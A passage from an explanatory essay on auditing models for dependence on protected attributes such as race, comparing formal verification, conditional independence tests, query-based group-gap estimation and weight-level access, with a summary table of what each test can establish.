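Developers can also repair a network until a proof succeeds. Ma and colleagues adjusted their networks so that changing the protected input provably could not change the decision for any of 100 chosen records. Across the full datasets, the average share of decisions that flipped when the protected input changed fell from 10.56 to 0.43 percent, and accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points. But changing race still flipped 1.48 percent of the income predictions, because the proof covered only the 100 records.

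All these models are tiny compared with modern language models. To test whether a modern language model depends on an input, an auditor has to rely mainly on queries.

### Looking for information beyond the permitted inputs

An auditor can check whether a model uses proxies by comparing its outputs between groups, but a lender may attribute any difference to income or repayment history. A test of *conditional independence* checks whether outputs still differ by group among applicants with the same permitted inputs. It requires records of inputs, outputs and group membership, but the auditor doesn't need to query the model.

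Ferrara describes a test of this kind, called CONDOR, for rankings produced by a secret formula. It predicts both the ranking and the protected attribute from the permitted inputs, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. If they are, the permitted inputs don't fully explain the link between group and rank.

The result of a conditional independence test depends on which inputs the auditor treats as permitted. The lender in the earlier example approves 80 non-members and 20 members by looking only at file length. If file length counts as permitted, the test finds nothing, because everyone with a long file gets a loan and no one with a short file does. If the auditor considers file length a proxy and leaves it out, the test finds the gap between members and non-members. Any model that receives only permitted inputs and always gives the same output for the same inputs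 satisfies conditional independence. The test is therefore most useful when the auditor doesn't know everything that goes into the model.

Subtracting predictions can also hide an interaction. Suppose the two groups in the lending model are equal in size and half of each group has a long file. At each file length, half the applicants are members and half get loans, so both predictions are always 0.5. Each remainder is +0.5 or −0.5, and all four combinations are equally common, so a simple version of the test detects no relationship, even though membership determines every decision once file length is known. Comparing members with non-members at each file length would reveal this, but when there are many permitted inputs, few applicants may match on all of them.

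A result may also lack statistical significance because there were too few applicants. With 100 people in each group and half of each approved, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in approval rates is about ±14 percentage points. Ferrara warns of a "no-power zone" in small groups, where the data can't reveal unfairness. An auditor should report the interval, since it shows how large a gap is still consistent with the data.

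An auditor who can query the model may need fewer queries if they choose the most informative cases. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) developed ALeBi, a method that estimates the largest difference in average output between any two groups and shows where differences are greatest. They derived limits on the number of queries it needs for a known class of models. One version still works when a company falsifies some of its answers to hide a gap, as long as the probability of falsification is below one half.

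ALeBi measures averages rather than dependence, and it doesn't hold permitted inputs fixed. The lending model with equal approval rates would have a gap of zero even though membership changes every decision.

### What deeper access adds

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at minimum be able to query a model, because its answers are concrete evidence about the system under audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than queries. Each position is reasonable for a different claim. Queries are enough to establish the 0.3 percent limit, but proof for every possible input usually requires the model's structure or weights.

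With access to the weights, an auditor can also calculate a limit on how steeply the output can change, which Theorem 5.1 requires, or erase a concept inside a network and see whether the outputs change. Casper and colleagues add that this access allows stronger attacks on a model and further training, both of which can reveal behaviour that ordinary queries miss.

Training data and code can show whether the developer removed a column before training and which permitted inputs are related to the forbidden attribute. They also let an auditor retrain the model with race included, to learn why it came to rely on zip code. Deployment documents can reveal rules that reject applicants before the model scores them. Even with this access, the auditor should query the live system, because the company may have supplied a different version of the model.

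Companies reasonably worry that an audit could expose their model. Ajarra and Basu note that some auditing methods reconstruct the model, which amounts to copying it. In their experiments, the auditor could estimate group differences accurately even though several different models remained consistent with the answers.

### Which test supports which claim

The table shows what an auditor can conclude if a test finds no use.

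| Test | Access needed | No dependence anywhere | No dependence in the population | No information | No internal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score of zero for one case | Queries | No | No | No | No |
| Exact interventional SHAP scores of zero over the whole extended support | Queries | Only over the extended support | Yes | No | No |
| Changing the input for 1,000 random applicants | Queries | No | For all but 0.3%, with 95% confidence | No | No |
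| Input absent from the model | Model structure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Completed formal verification | Weights or trees | Yes, for the outputs and region verified | Yes, if the region includes the population | No | No |
| Conditional independence test | Records with group membership | No | No | Only beyond the permitted inputs, and within sampling error | No |
| Active estimate of group gaps | Queries and group membership | No | No | Only that average outputs are similar | No |
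| Erasing a concept and comparing outputs | Weights | No | No | No | Only if the erasure removed everything the later layers could use |

For verifiers that check decisions, such as the one in *FairQuant*, a "yes" applies to the decision and not to the score behind it.

### What attribution is still good for

Most of these tests require the auditor to choose which input to check. Attribution scores every input at once, so it can point to one that nobody had thought to test, as it did with the printed annotations on the COVID-19 X-rays.

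For tables, this advantage is smaller than it seems. Changing each of 30 yes/no inputs in turn for 1,000 applicants takes 31,000 model outputs, fewer than Bilodeau and colleagues used to compute SHAP scores for one case. Attribution helps more with images and text, which have too many pixels or words to test one by one. It can also find inputs that substitute for each other, such as the woman's name and the phrase "women's chess club" in the earlier résumé example, where deleting only one changes nothing.

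An exact interventional attribution score other than zero also proves that the model does use the input. The lender can check this with two queries, using one of the pairs of cases behind the score.
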